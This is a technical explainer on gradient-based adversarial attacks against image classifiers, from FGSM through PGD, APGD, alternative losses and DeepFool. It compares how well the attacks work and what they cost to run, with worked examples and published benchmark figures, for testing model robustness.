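# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers after FGSM: how they work and how they compare in speed and success

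## What FGSM does and what must be decided before choosing another attack

An image classifier gives an image one label from a fixed list, and nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Often a person cannot tell the altered image from the original. A spammer may want such an input to get past a filter, while a tester may only want to know how badly a model can fail. An attack searches for these failures deliberately, because random trials are likely to miss rare ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a fault that occurs once in a billion cases.

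The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which three Google researchers published in 2014, needs about the least computation of any search for adversarial images. It shifts every value in the image by the same small amount, in one step. Many later attacks build on it, mostly using more computation to achieve a higher success rate, a smaller change to the image or less dependence on the model's internals.

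### From an image to a label

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities, without changing the order of the classes. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. An attacker who will accept any wrong label has to push the margin below zero.

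Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the true class less probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights, while an attack holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with the image. This input gradient, written ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and one backward pass (backpropagation) gives the whole gradient.

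The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original. Four norms measure its size:

- ℓ0 counts the values that change.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use ℓ0 to count the pixels that differ, and they count a pixel once however many of its three colours differ. Other papers may count differently, so ℓ0 figures from two papers may not match. They also concede that no norm perfectly measures what people see. The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm.

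### From L-BFGS to a single step

The first attack on deep image classifiers to draw wide attention was slow. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l, with every value still between 0 and 1. An optimiser cannot easily work with the label itself, because the label does not change at all until it suddenly flips. So they minimised a sum instead:

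c·|δ| + L(x + δ, l)

The loss term pushes the image towards label l, and c sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalised. The attack minimises the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and searches for a value of c that gives a wrong label at the smallest distance. Each value of c requires a new optimisation with many passes through the network.

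The attack reduced two small networks to 0% accuracy on MNIST, a set of 28×28 handwritten digits, with an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square). Random noise about sixteen times as large left roughly half the digits correctly labelled. The attack also worked on purely linear classifiers, in one case with a distortion of 0.062, which counts against the idea that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks explains why such attacks work.

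Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the linear case as the clue. If networks behave almost linearly near an image, a perturbation that is best for a linear model should do damage to a network as well, and nobody needs an optimiser to find it. FGSM is that perturbation:

x' = clip(x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here y is the true label, sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0 according to its sign, and clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. FGSM has one setting, ε, and takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the tester checks whether the predicted label changed.

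For a linear model under an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM loses nothing by ignoring the sizes of the gradient entries and using only their signs. A perturbation δ changes the score w·x + b by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. The budget lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker raises the score most by setting each δᵢ to ε times the sign of wᵢ. The total change is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. Values with small weights contribute less to this total, but there is no reason to move them less. The step is still optimal after clipping, because the same reasoning applies to each value separately. For a network, FGSM uses ∇L in place of w and so maximises the linear approximation of the loss, L(x) + ∇L·δ.

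Tiny changes are enough because their effects on the score add up. If the weights average m in absolute size and the image has d values, changing each value by ε can move the score by ε·m·d. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer exact even for a linear model, because the cross-entropy gradient combines the effects of all the wrong classes, while the best attack may target only one. At the same ε, Goodfellow and colleagues still measured 99.9% error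 on a linear softmax classifier for all ten digits and 89.4% on a maxout network, a type of deep network built from linear pieces.

### A linear example with three values

Suppose an "image" has three values, all 0.5, and the margin between its true class and the only other class is

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.05

which comes to 0.7. To change the label an attacker must take away slightly more than 0.7. How small the change can be depends on the norm, and in each case the answer is the margin divided by some measure of the weights (2, −1, 0.5).

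| Norm to keep small | Divide 0.7 by | Smallest change | The perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute weights, 3.5 | 0.20 | (−0.20, +0.20, −0.20) |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the weights, 2.29 | 0.31 | (−0.27, +0.13, −0.07) |
| ℓ1 | largest absolute weight, 2 | 0.35 | (−0.35, 0, 0) |

The ℓ∞ row is the FGSM step, which changes every value by the same amount. The ℓ2 solution changes each value in proportion to its weight, and the ℓ1 solution changes only the value with the most effect on the output. The ℓ1 solution is therefore also the best in ℓ0. No other single value would be enough, because the second would have to rise by 0.7 and can rise by only 0.5.

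The smallest successful perturbation in one norm can be larger than necessary in another. The FGSM step has an ℓ1 size of 0.60, when 0.35 would be enough, and the ℓ1 solution has an ℓ∞ size of 0.35, when 0.20 would be enough. So a model's resistance to FGSM at some ε is not evidence that it resists attacks that change a few values by a large amount.

### Where real networks depart from this

In the example, the margin falls in a straight line as ε grows, but networks are less regular. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, stayed at about 63% to 69% over a sixteenfold range of ε, from 2/255 to 32/255.

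The gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the gradient of its logits is constant within each region of image space but differs between regions. FGSM computes the gradient once, at x, and then moves to a corner of the allowed box. If the gradient changes direction along the way, some of the signs FGSM used may be wrong.

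How much the gradient turns is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits of one digit along the FGSM direction and found them conspicuously piecewise linear, with the wrong label stable over a wide range of ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions, and that there is more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper treats this as falsifying the linear explanation. It probably falsifies the strict version, but the total turn matters more to an attacker than the number of borders between regions, because a step can cross many borders while the gradient hardly turns.

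*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures how much the gradient turns within the box around an image. Its measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point of the box. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. The paper follows a network on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour images) through adversarial training, which here means training on examples made by FGSM with ε = 8/255. For about the first twenty passes through the training data, FGSM was nearly as strong as an attack that repeats small gradient steps within the same budget, whose average loss was at most 5% higher. Around the 23rd pass, alignment collapsed. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% while accuracy under the repeated steps fell from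 40.1% to 0.0%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network seem more robust than before.

Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same thing on ImageNet. They trained a network on one-step adversarial examples, and at ε = 16/255 its accuracy was 73.9% under the one-step attack but 1.5% when the attack was repeated in small steps. They also found that a network trained on FGSM images can score higher on them than on clean images, which they call label leaking. It happens because FGSM uses the true label to build a simple perturbation, and the network can learn to infer the label from that pattern. They avoid this by computing the gradient with the model's predicted label.

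Although FGSM is a crude method, any adversarial example it finds is real. Its failure to find one is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM was never meant to be a strong attack for evaluation and should never be the only attack in a test.

### Choosing the kind of attack

The first thing to decide is how much access the attacker has to the model, because that rules out most of the alternatives. White-box attacks need the model's weights and gradients. Score-based attacks need only the class scores the model returns for submitted images, and decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image on a surrogate model, without querying the target, and hopes that the target makes the same mistake.

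*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a tester should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the right to submit queries. Carlini and colleagues go further and assume full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues also estimate that white-box attacks on the standard image datasets generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at ε = 8/255, while it is not unusual for a black-box attack to take over 100,000 queries. Someone who has the weights should therefore start with gradients and use black-box attacks mainly to check for gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although the model is not robust.

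The next choice is between a fixed-budget attack, such as FGSM, which looks for any misclassification within a given ε, and a minimum-norm attack, such as L-BFGS, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. A fixed-budget attack directly tests whether a model meets a stated standard. Minimum-norm attacks are convenient for measuring how accuracy declines as the budget grows, because one run gives a distance for each image, and sorting the distances gives the whole curve. A fixed-budget attack can produce the same curve, but the tester has to run it again for each ε or search for the threshold image by image.

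The next choices are the norm and ε, which by custom depend on the dataset. Most published comparisons use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32×32 pixels, hence the 3,072 values above. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, much larger photographs and a validation set of 50,000 images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. These thresholds come from earlier literature, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Values in ordinary image files run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight brightness levels.

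The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not equivalent, because a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that ε = 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. This objection matters if a deployed system includes a detector, but it matters less for comparing models, since hundreds of other results use the same budget. A meaningful budget must be below ε = 0.5, because at that size an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess.

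Last, the attack may be untargeted and accept any wrong class, or targeted and aim for a particular one. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one dog breed to another. FGSM becomes targeted if one computes the loss for the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Results for targeted attacks depend on how the target is chosen, so Carlini and Wagner report them separately for a random wrong class, the easiest class to reach and the hardest.

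Aiming at a specific class sometimes causes more errors than an untargeted attack, even though the untargeted task is in theory always easier. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with repeated steps at ε = 16/255. Stepping away from the true class reduced accuracy to 25.9%, while stepping towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability reduced it to 0.7%.

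### Measuring success and cost

Attack success rate is the share of tested images on which the attack causes the intended error. Papers differ on whether images that the model already gets wrong count as successes. For example, Kurakin and colleagues' ordinary network had 78.4% accuracy on clean images and 29.5% under a one-step attack at 16/255. The success rate is 70.5% if every error counts, but about 62% if it covers only images the network originally classified correctly (assuming that the attack corrected none of the others).

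Robust accuracy avoids this ambiguity by measuring the share of all images that the model still labels correctly under attack at a given ε. The exact value would account for every perturbation within that budget, but computing it is intractable for all but small networks. Testing with particular attacks therefore gives only an upper bound, which a better attack can lower.

The computation in a gradient attack is measured in passes, where a pass is one forward or backward run through the network. Black-box attacks are measured in queries, where a query is one image submitted and its answer read. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, calls passes "queries", which can confuse a reader used to the black-box literature. Counting iterations is not enough, because one iteration usually takes two passes, and restarts or internal searches add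 more. Running time includes everything but depends on the code and the hardware. In *AttackBench*'s CIFAR-10 tests under ℓ∞, two nearly identical attacks from different software libraries each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but one took 282 seconds and the other 692.

An attack's running time also doesn't measure a model's robustness. If an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, but succeeds equally well on both, the first model is no more robust than the second.

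A success rate is of little use without knowing how large the perturbations were. Cinà and colleagues counted an attack as successful whatever the size of its perturbation. FGSM with a search over ε succeeded on 97.6% of images, using 40 forward and 20 backward passes and taking 7.9 seconds. The best ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 100% and took 626 seconds. On a score from 0 to 100 for how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations that any tested attack found, FGSM got 62.9 and the other attack 97.6.

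Changing the model changes the error rate just as much. A maxout network had 89.4% error under FGSM on MNIST, while the same kind of network had 17.9% after adversarial training. The rankings of defences and attacks can also depend on the settings. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that which of two defences looks more robust can change with the budget or the number of iterations. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) found that repeated FGSM produced better adversarial images on ImageNet than single-step FGSM up to about ε = 48/255, but did not improve with larger budgets.

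## Finding an error within a fixed budget by repeated gradient steps

FGSM uses its whole budget in one step, based on the gradient at the original image. An attacker with time for more passes can take a shorter step, compute the gradient again at the new point and correct the direction. The most widely used fixed-budget attacks all repeat this loop, but they differ in starting point, step length and the loss they are designed to increase.

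### Repeating the step

Suppose an attacker can change two input values by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the margin is

0.6 − a − 0.2b + ab

The unchanged input has a margin of 0.6. Raising either value lowers the margin at first, so FGSM raises both by the full amount and reaches (1, 1), where the margin is 0.4 and the label is still correct. A shorter FGSM step would also fail, because the margin never drops below 0.24 along the line a = b. Both steps fail because of the term ab, which makes the margin increase with b once a exceeds 0.2.

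Two steps of half the length succeed. The first leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.25. From there, raising a still lowers the margin, but raising b now increases it. The second step therefore raises a and lowers b, reaching (1, 0), where the margin is −0.4. Two more steps would reach (1, −1), where the margin is −1.2, the lowest value within the budget. In those steps a stays at 1 because the attack cuts off any change that exceeds the budget.

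*Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced this procedure as the basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers call I-FGSM. It starts at the original image and repeats the update

x' ← clip(x' + α·sign(∇L(x', y)))

Here α is the step size, and clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original and within the valid range. The paper sets α to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in brightness levels. This gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16, a few more than needed to reach the edge of the budget, while keeping computation modest.

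Repeating the gradient step gained little over FGSM on ImageNet. Aiming the steps at the least likely class helped more, even at small budgets. At ε = 4/255, Kurakin and colleagues measured 28.1% accuracy under BIM and 5.5% under repeated steps towards that class. Repeated steps also had a clear advantage for testers because they avoided the label leaking that can spoil a test with FGSM, presumably because their perturbations are harder for a network to recognise.

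### Random starts and restarts

BIM always follows the same path from the same image, and that path may end at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) from random starting points the standard alternative. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) With an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

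1. Choose a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the loss at that point and its gradient.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget, by moving any value that lies too far from its original to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and stop if the label becomes wrong.
6. If the label is still correct, restart from a new random point until no restarts remain.

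The image counts as robust only if every run fails. Under ℓ∞, projection is the same as BIM's clipping, so PGD without the random start is BIM. Under ℓ2, the attack usually scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε.

To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the losses at those maxima were very similar and had no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist all such attacks.

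Adding steps and restarts still revealed more errors in the adversarially trained networks. The pass counts below are twice the number of gradient steps, but an attack that stops at the first error uses fewer passes.

| Network and budget | Attack | Accuracy left | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | none | 98.8% | – |
| | FGSM | 95.6% | 2 |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 80 |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | 200 |
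| | PGD, 20 runs of 40 steps | 90.4% | 1,600 |
| | PGD, 20 runs of 100 steps | 89.3% | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | none | 87.3% | – |
| | FGSM | 56.1% | 2 |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 14 |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 40 |

The MNIST runs used steps of 0.01, so a pixel value that starts at one edge of the budget needs 60 steps to reach the other. This may partly explain why 100 steps did better than 40. The extra steps matter mainly against models with some resistance, since FGSM alone reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

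Restarts can reveal errors that longer runs miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) presents a CIFAR-10 model with 57.4% robust accuracy. An attack of 100 steps without restarts lowered this only to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

The steps must also be large enough, taken together, to use the budget. In the two-value example, two steps of 0.25 end at (0.5, 0) with a margin of 0.1, so the attack fails. This mistake still occurs in published tests. In tests on classifiers of cybersecurity data, PGD surprisingly did less damage than FGSM, which *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) attributes to PGD's steps of 0.01. PGD matched FGSM only with steps of 0.05 or more. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) chose the step size at random instead,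 and outperformed ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy can fail as a guide for an attack. Its gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits z:

∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i

The sum runs over the wrong classes i, and p_i is the probability the model gives class i. If the model is almost certain of the true class y, then p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the weights are close to 0 too. Computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one, but a gradient rounded to zero has no sign and leaves the image unchanged.

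A model can get into this state without becoming more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 100 leaves every predicted label unchanged but increases a margin of 5 to 500. With two classes, the probability of the wrong class then falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, as did replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 78.94% under every version of PGD they tried with cross-entropy, but the margin loss brought it down to about 40%. On another defence, accuracy stayed above 85% with cross-entropy and fell below 2% with the margin loss. So Mądry and colleagues' conjecture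 about PGD cannot hold for cross-entropy on every model, because PGD can find many more errors with another loss computed from the same logits.

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner used in their attack, is the margin with its sign reversed:

margin loss = (largest wrong logit) − z_y

It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, and confidence does not shrink it.

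Even when its gradients are usable, increasing the cross-entropy does not always bring an attack closer to success. If there are only two classes, any probability the true class loses goes to the other, but with ten it may spread over several classes without any of them taking the lead. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of the same image. In one, the true class had a probability of 30.25% and the most probable wrong class had 20.24%, so the attack failed with a cross-entropy of 1.196. In the other, the true class had 34.74% but a wrong class had 57.45%, so the attack succeeded with a lower cross-entropy of 1.057.

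Whether the margin loss works better than cross-entropy depends on the model. On one adversarially trained network, Liu and colleagues found that only cross-entropy PGD succeeded on 1.84% of images, and only a margin-loss attack succeeded on 1.57%. On a network trained with a different defence, the margin-loss attack succeeded on 53.70% of images and cross-entropy PGD on 48.47%. A tester who runs both attacks and counts every success will do at least as well as with either one alone.

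Croce and Hein proposed a third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the true class has the 5, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If all three are multiplied by 100, the loss is −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to each logit does not change the loss either, so the loss, like the predicted label, is unaffected by shifting or rescaling the logits. It lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when the label changes. The denominator favours points where the runner-up is close to the true class and well ahead of the third class.

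Across the models that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy under attack was up to 21 percentage points higher with the margin loss than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. DLR is thus the safer choice if the tester has time for only one, but it requires at least three classes.

Its targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with that of a chosen class t, and changes the denominator so that the loss cannot become constant:

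targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Croce and Hein ran the attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, these targeted runs lowered accuracy further than five untargeted runs in 35 of 36 comparisons. For one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted runs and 35.93% under the targeted ones. On MNIST, the untargeted runs mostly did better.

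### Letting the attack set its own step size

With a fixed step size, PGD can get stuck even when the loss is well chosen. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that each step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same moves forever. This often happens at the edge of the budget, where the attack steps back and forth past the best point. In one run on a CIFAR-10 model, PGD began to alternate between two points after 845 iterations, so further steps would have been wasted.

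Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced, starts with long steps to explore the box and shortens them when progress stalls. The first step size η is 2ε, enough to cross the whole box. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary PGD step of size η and project the result back into the budget.
2. Move only three quarters of the way to that result, add a quarter of the previous move, and project again. The added part is momentum, which many transfer attacks also use.
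3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At a checkpoint, review the steps since the last checkpoint. If fewer than 75% of them raised the loss, halve η and return to the best point. Do the same if η did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

The checkpoints get closer together as the run proceeds. In a run of 100 iterations, they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If APGD halves η at each one, the step size ends at ε/128. Because the checkpoints are fixed fractions of the run, a longer run explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. The tester has to choose only the loss, the number of iterations and the number of restarts. A separate version of APGD handles ℓ1 budgets.

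Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The PGD versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had five runs of 100 iterations. The middle columns below give average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the version with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six.

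| Loss | PGD | APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The last column understates APGD's practical advantage because it compares APGD with the best of six PGD versions, and a tester would have to run all six to learn which one is best. Still, APGD's average gain is only one or two points, while switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses gained more than four. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, where gradients work well, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 44.56%, and PGD with a step of ε/4 left it at 44.83%.

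On the defences where PGD beat APGD, the best version of PGD was mostly the one with a very large step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so badly that a partly random search works better than careful gradient ascent. If steps of 2ε beat shorter ones in a test, the tester should therefore suspect gradient masking and add an attack that doesn't follow the gradient of the loss.

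Doldo and colleagues conclude the opposite, that plain PGD often beats APGD. On one CIFAR-10 model, their APGD reduced accuracy to 69.35% and their PGD reduced it to 62.02%. But Croce and Hein's APGD reduced the same model's accuracy to 61.47% with the same loss, ε and total of 500 gradient steps. The two papers' PGD figures agree to within 0.2 points, so the discrepancy probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD, and their result is weak evidence against the method. On three of their seven models, the two attacks' results were within 1.3 points of each other.

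Liu and colleagues found that APGD fooled one network on nearly all the images that PGD did, plus another 0.73% of the dataset. They also report that APGD performs poorly with 20 iterations or fewer, but they split those iterations among five restarts, so each run had at most four. Croce and Hein gave APGD 25 iterations in a single run, and it reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum on all four models they tried.

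Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), changes its loss as it runs. It first lowers the probability of the true class. Later stages lower the probabilities of lower-ranked classes one after another, so that the probability of the leading wrong class rises. With 500 iterations, SDM succeeded on 54.3% of images on average across four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 50.1% for APGD and 49.3% for cross-entropy PGD. A margin-loss attack with the same budget reached 52.5%, so much of SDM's lead over APGD may come from the loss rather than the stages.

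### Steps, restarts and their cost

Each iteration of BIM, PGD or APGD takes two passes through the network, one forward and one backward. Checking for success adds almost no computation, because the next iteration's forward pass already gives the predicted label. Croce and Hein also attacked the pre-trained model that Mosbach examined, using ε = 8/255 and all 10,000 test images. Their results show what different ways of using the passes achieve.

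| Attack | Passes per image, at most | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (step ε/4), cross-entropy, 5 runs of 100 | 1,000 | 57.13% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, 5 runs of 100 | 1,000 | 57.00% |
| APGD, DLR, 5 runs of 100 | 1,000 | 56.96% |
| APGD, margin loss, 5 runs of 100 | 1,000 | 56.20% |
| APGD, targeted DLR, 9 runs of 100 | 1,800 | 54.94% |
| PGD, about 1,000 runs of 100 (Mosbach, 1,000 images) | 200,000 | 52.9% |

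Attacks aimed at nine different classes found about half as many errors as the 1,000 restarts did, using less than 1% of the passes. The true gap may be even smaller, because Mosbach's figure comes from only 1,000 images and could easily be off by three points by chance.

A sensible first test is therefore to run APGD with cross-entropy for 100 iterations, which takes 200 passes, and then run targeted DLR on the images the model still classifies correctly. Cross-entropy is worth keeping because it sometimes succeeds where the other losses fail. It also did best in Croce and Hein's tests of randomized models, where lowering the model's confidence makes an error more likely to recur. Attacks on such models take more computation, and Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every step. For comparison, the attack ensemble AutoAttack can use up to 7,566 passes on an image, according to Scionis,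 Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

Those who prefer fixed-step PGD can start with a step of ε/4 and enough iterations to cross the box several times. *MemLoss* (2025) uses five runs of 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 8/255, and reports that more steps or restarts lowered accuracy only slightly. Adding steps or restarts is a useful check, but Mosbach's result shows that the tester should also vary the loss and the target class. Small cuts in iterations do limited harm when the attacks are already diverse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the steps in AutoAttack from 100 to 40 and dropped one of its four attacks, and the measured accuracy was about half a point higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard.

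Testers can also save time without losing accuracy by stopping the attack on each image once it succeeds. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of two or three steps on the images where it succeeded in tests on twelve robust models, but that the standard versions in three popular attack libraries ran to the last iteration anyway. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last point rather than the best one, so a tester should record any error that occurs during the run.

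Images that the attack fails to fool take the most iterations, because the attack never stops early. Doldo and colleagues avoid most of these iterations by storing a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stopping when one recurs, which indicates that PGD has entered a cycle. With a limit of 1,000 iterations, this gave exactly the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD and reduced total iterations by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models and by up to 96% on the CIFAR models. On two CIFAR-100 models, PGD rarely entered a cycle, and the reduction was under 2%.

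## Finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error

A fixed-budget test at 8/255 counts an image as a failure whether the smallest perturbation that causes an error is 1/255 or 7.9/255, but counts it as robust if that perturbation is 8.1/255. Measuring the size of the smallest such perturbation for each image distinguishes these cases.

Finding the smallest perturbation also avoids relying on a single budget, since the choice of budget can affect which of two models looks better. Scionis and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 models that kept 71.1% and 58.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but the second model was more accurate at larger budgets. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten different ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them changed rank by at least five places. If a table has room for only one number, it can give the median distance, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed,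 as Cinà and colleagues point out.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error is NP-hard. A minimum-norm attack returns the smallest one it finds, which may be larger than the true minimum. A weak attack therefore overstates the classifier's robustness, just as a weak fixed-budget attack does.

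### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

In the linear example with three values, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary was the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply this rule to a network by pretending that it is linear around the current image. Let y be the label the network gives the original image. The attack works like this:

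1. For each other class k, compute the logit gap m_k = z_y − z_k and the gradient g_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y, which is the direction in which k catches up with y fastest.
2. Estimate the distance to the boundary with class k as m_k / ‖g_k‖₂, and pick the class with the smallest estimate.
3. Add the step r = (m_k / ‖g_k‖₂²)·g_k to the image.
4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes, and lengthen the total perturbation by 2% so that it crosses the boundary and doesn't just touch it.

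For ℓ∞, the estimate in step 2 becomes m_k / ‖g_k‖₁ and the step becomes (m_k / ‖g_k‖₁)·sign(g_k). This looks like an FGSM step, except that the attack computes the step size for each image.

Suppose an attacker changes two input values by a and b, and the margin is

1 − a − b + a²

The boundary, where the margin is zero, is a curve. At the original image the margin is 1 and falls equally fast as a or b increases. DeepFool's first step therefore goes to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at that rate. The true margin there is 0.25, because of the a² term. At this point the margin's slope in a is zero, so the second step raises only b and reaches (0.5, 0.75), where the margin is exactly 0. The extra 2% lowers the margin to about −0.015, and the attack stops.

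Before that last stretch, the perturbation has a length of 0.90. The nearest point on the curve is about (0.31, 0.79), at a distance of 0.845. DeepFool moved too far along a in its first step, and the method has no step that corrects this.

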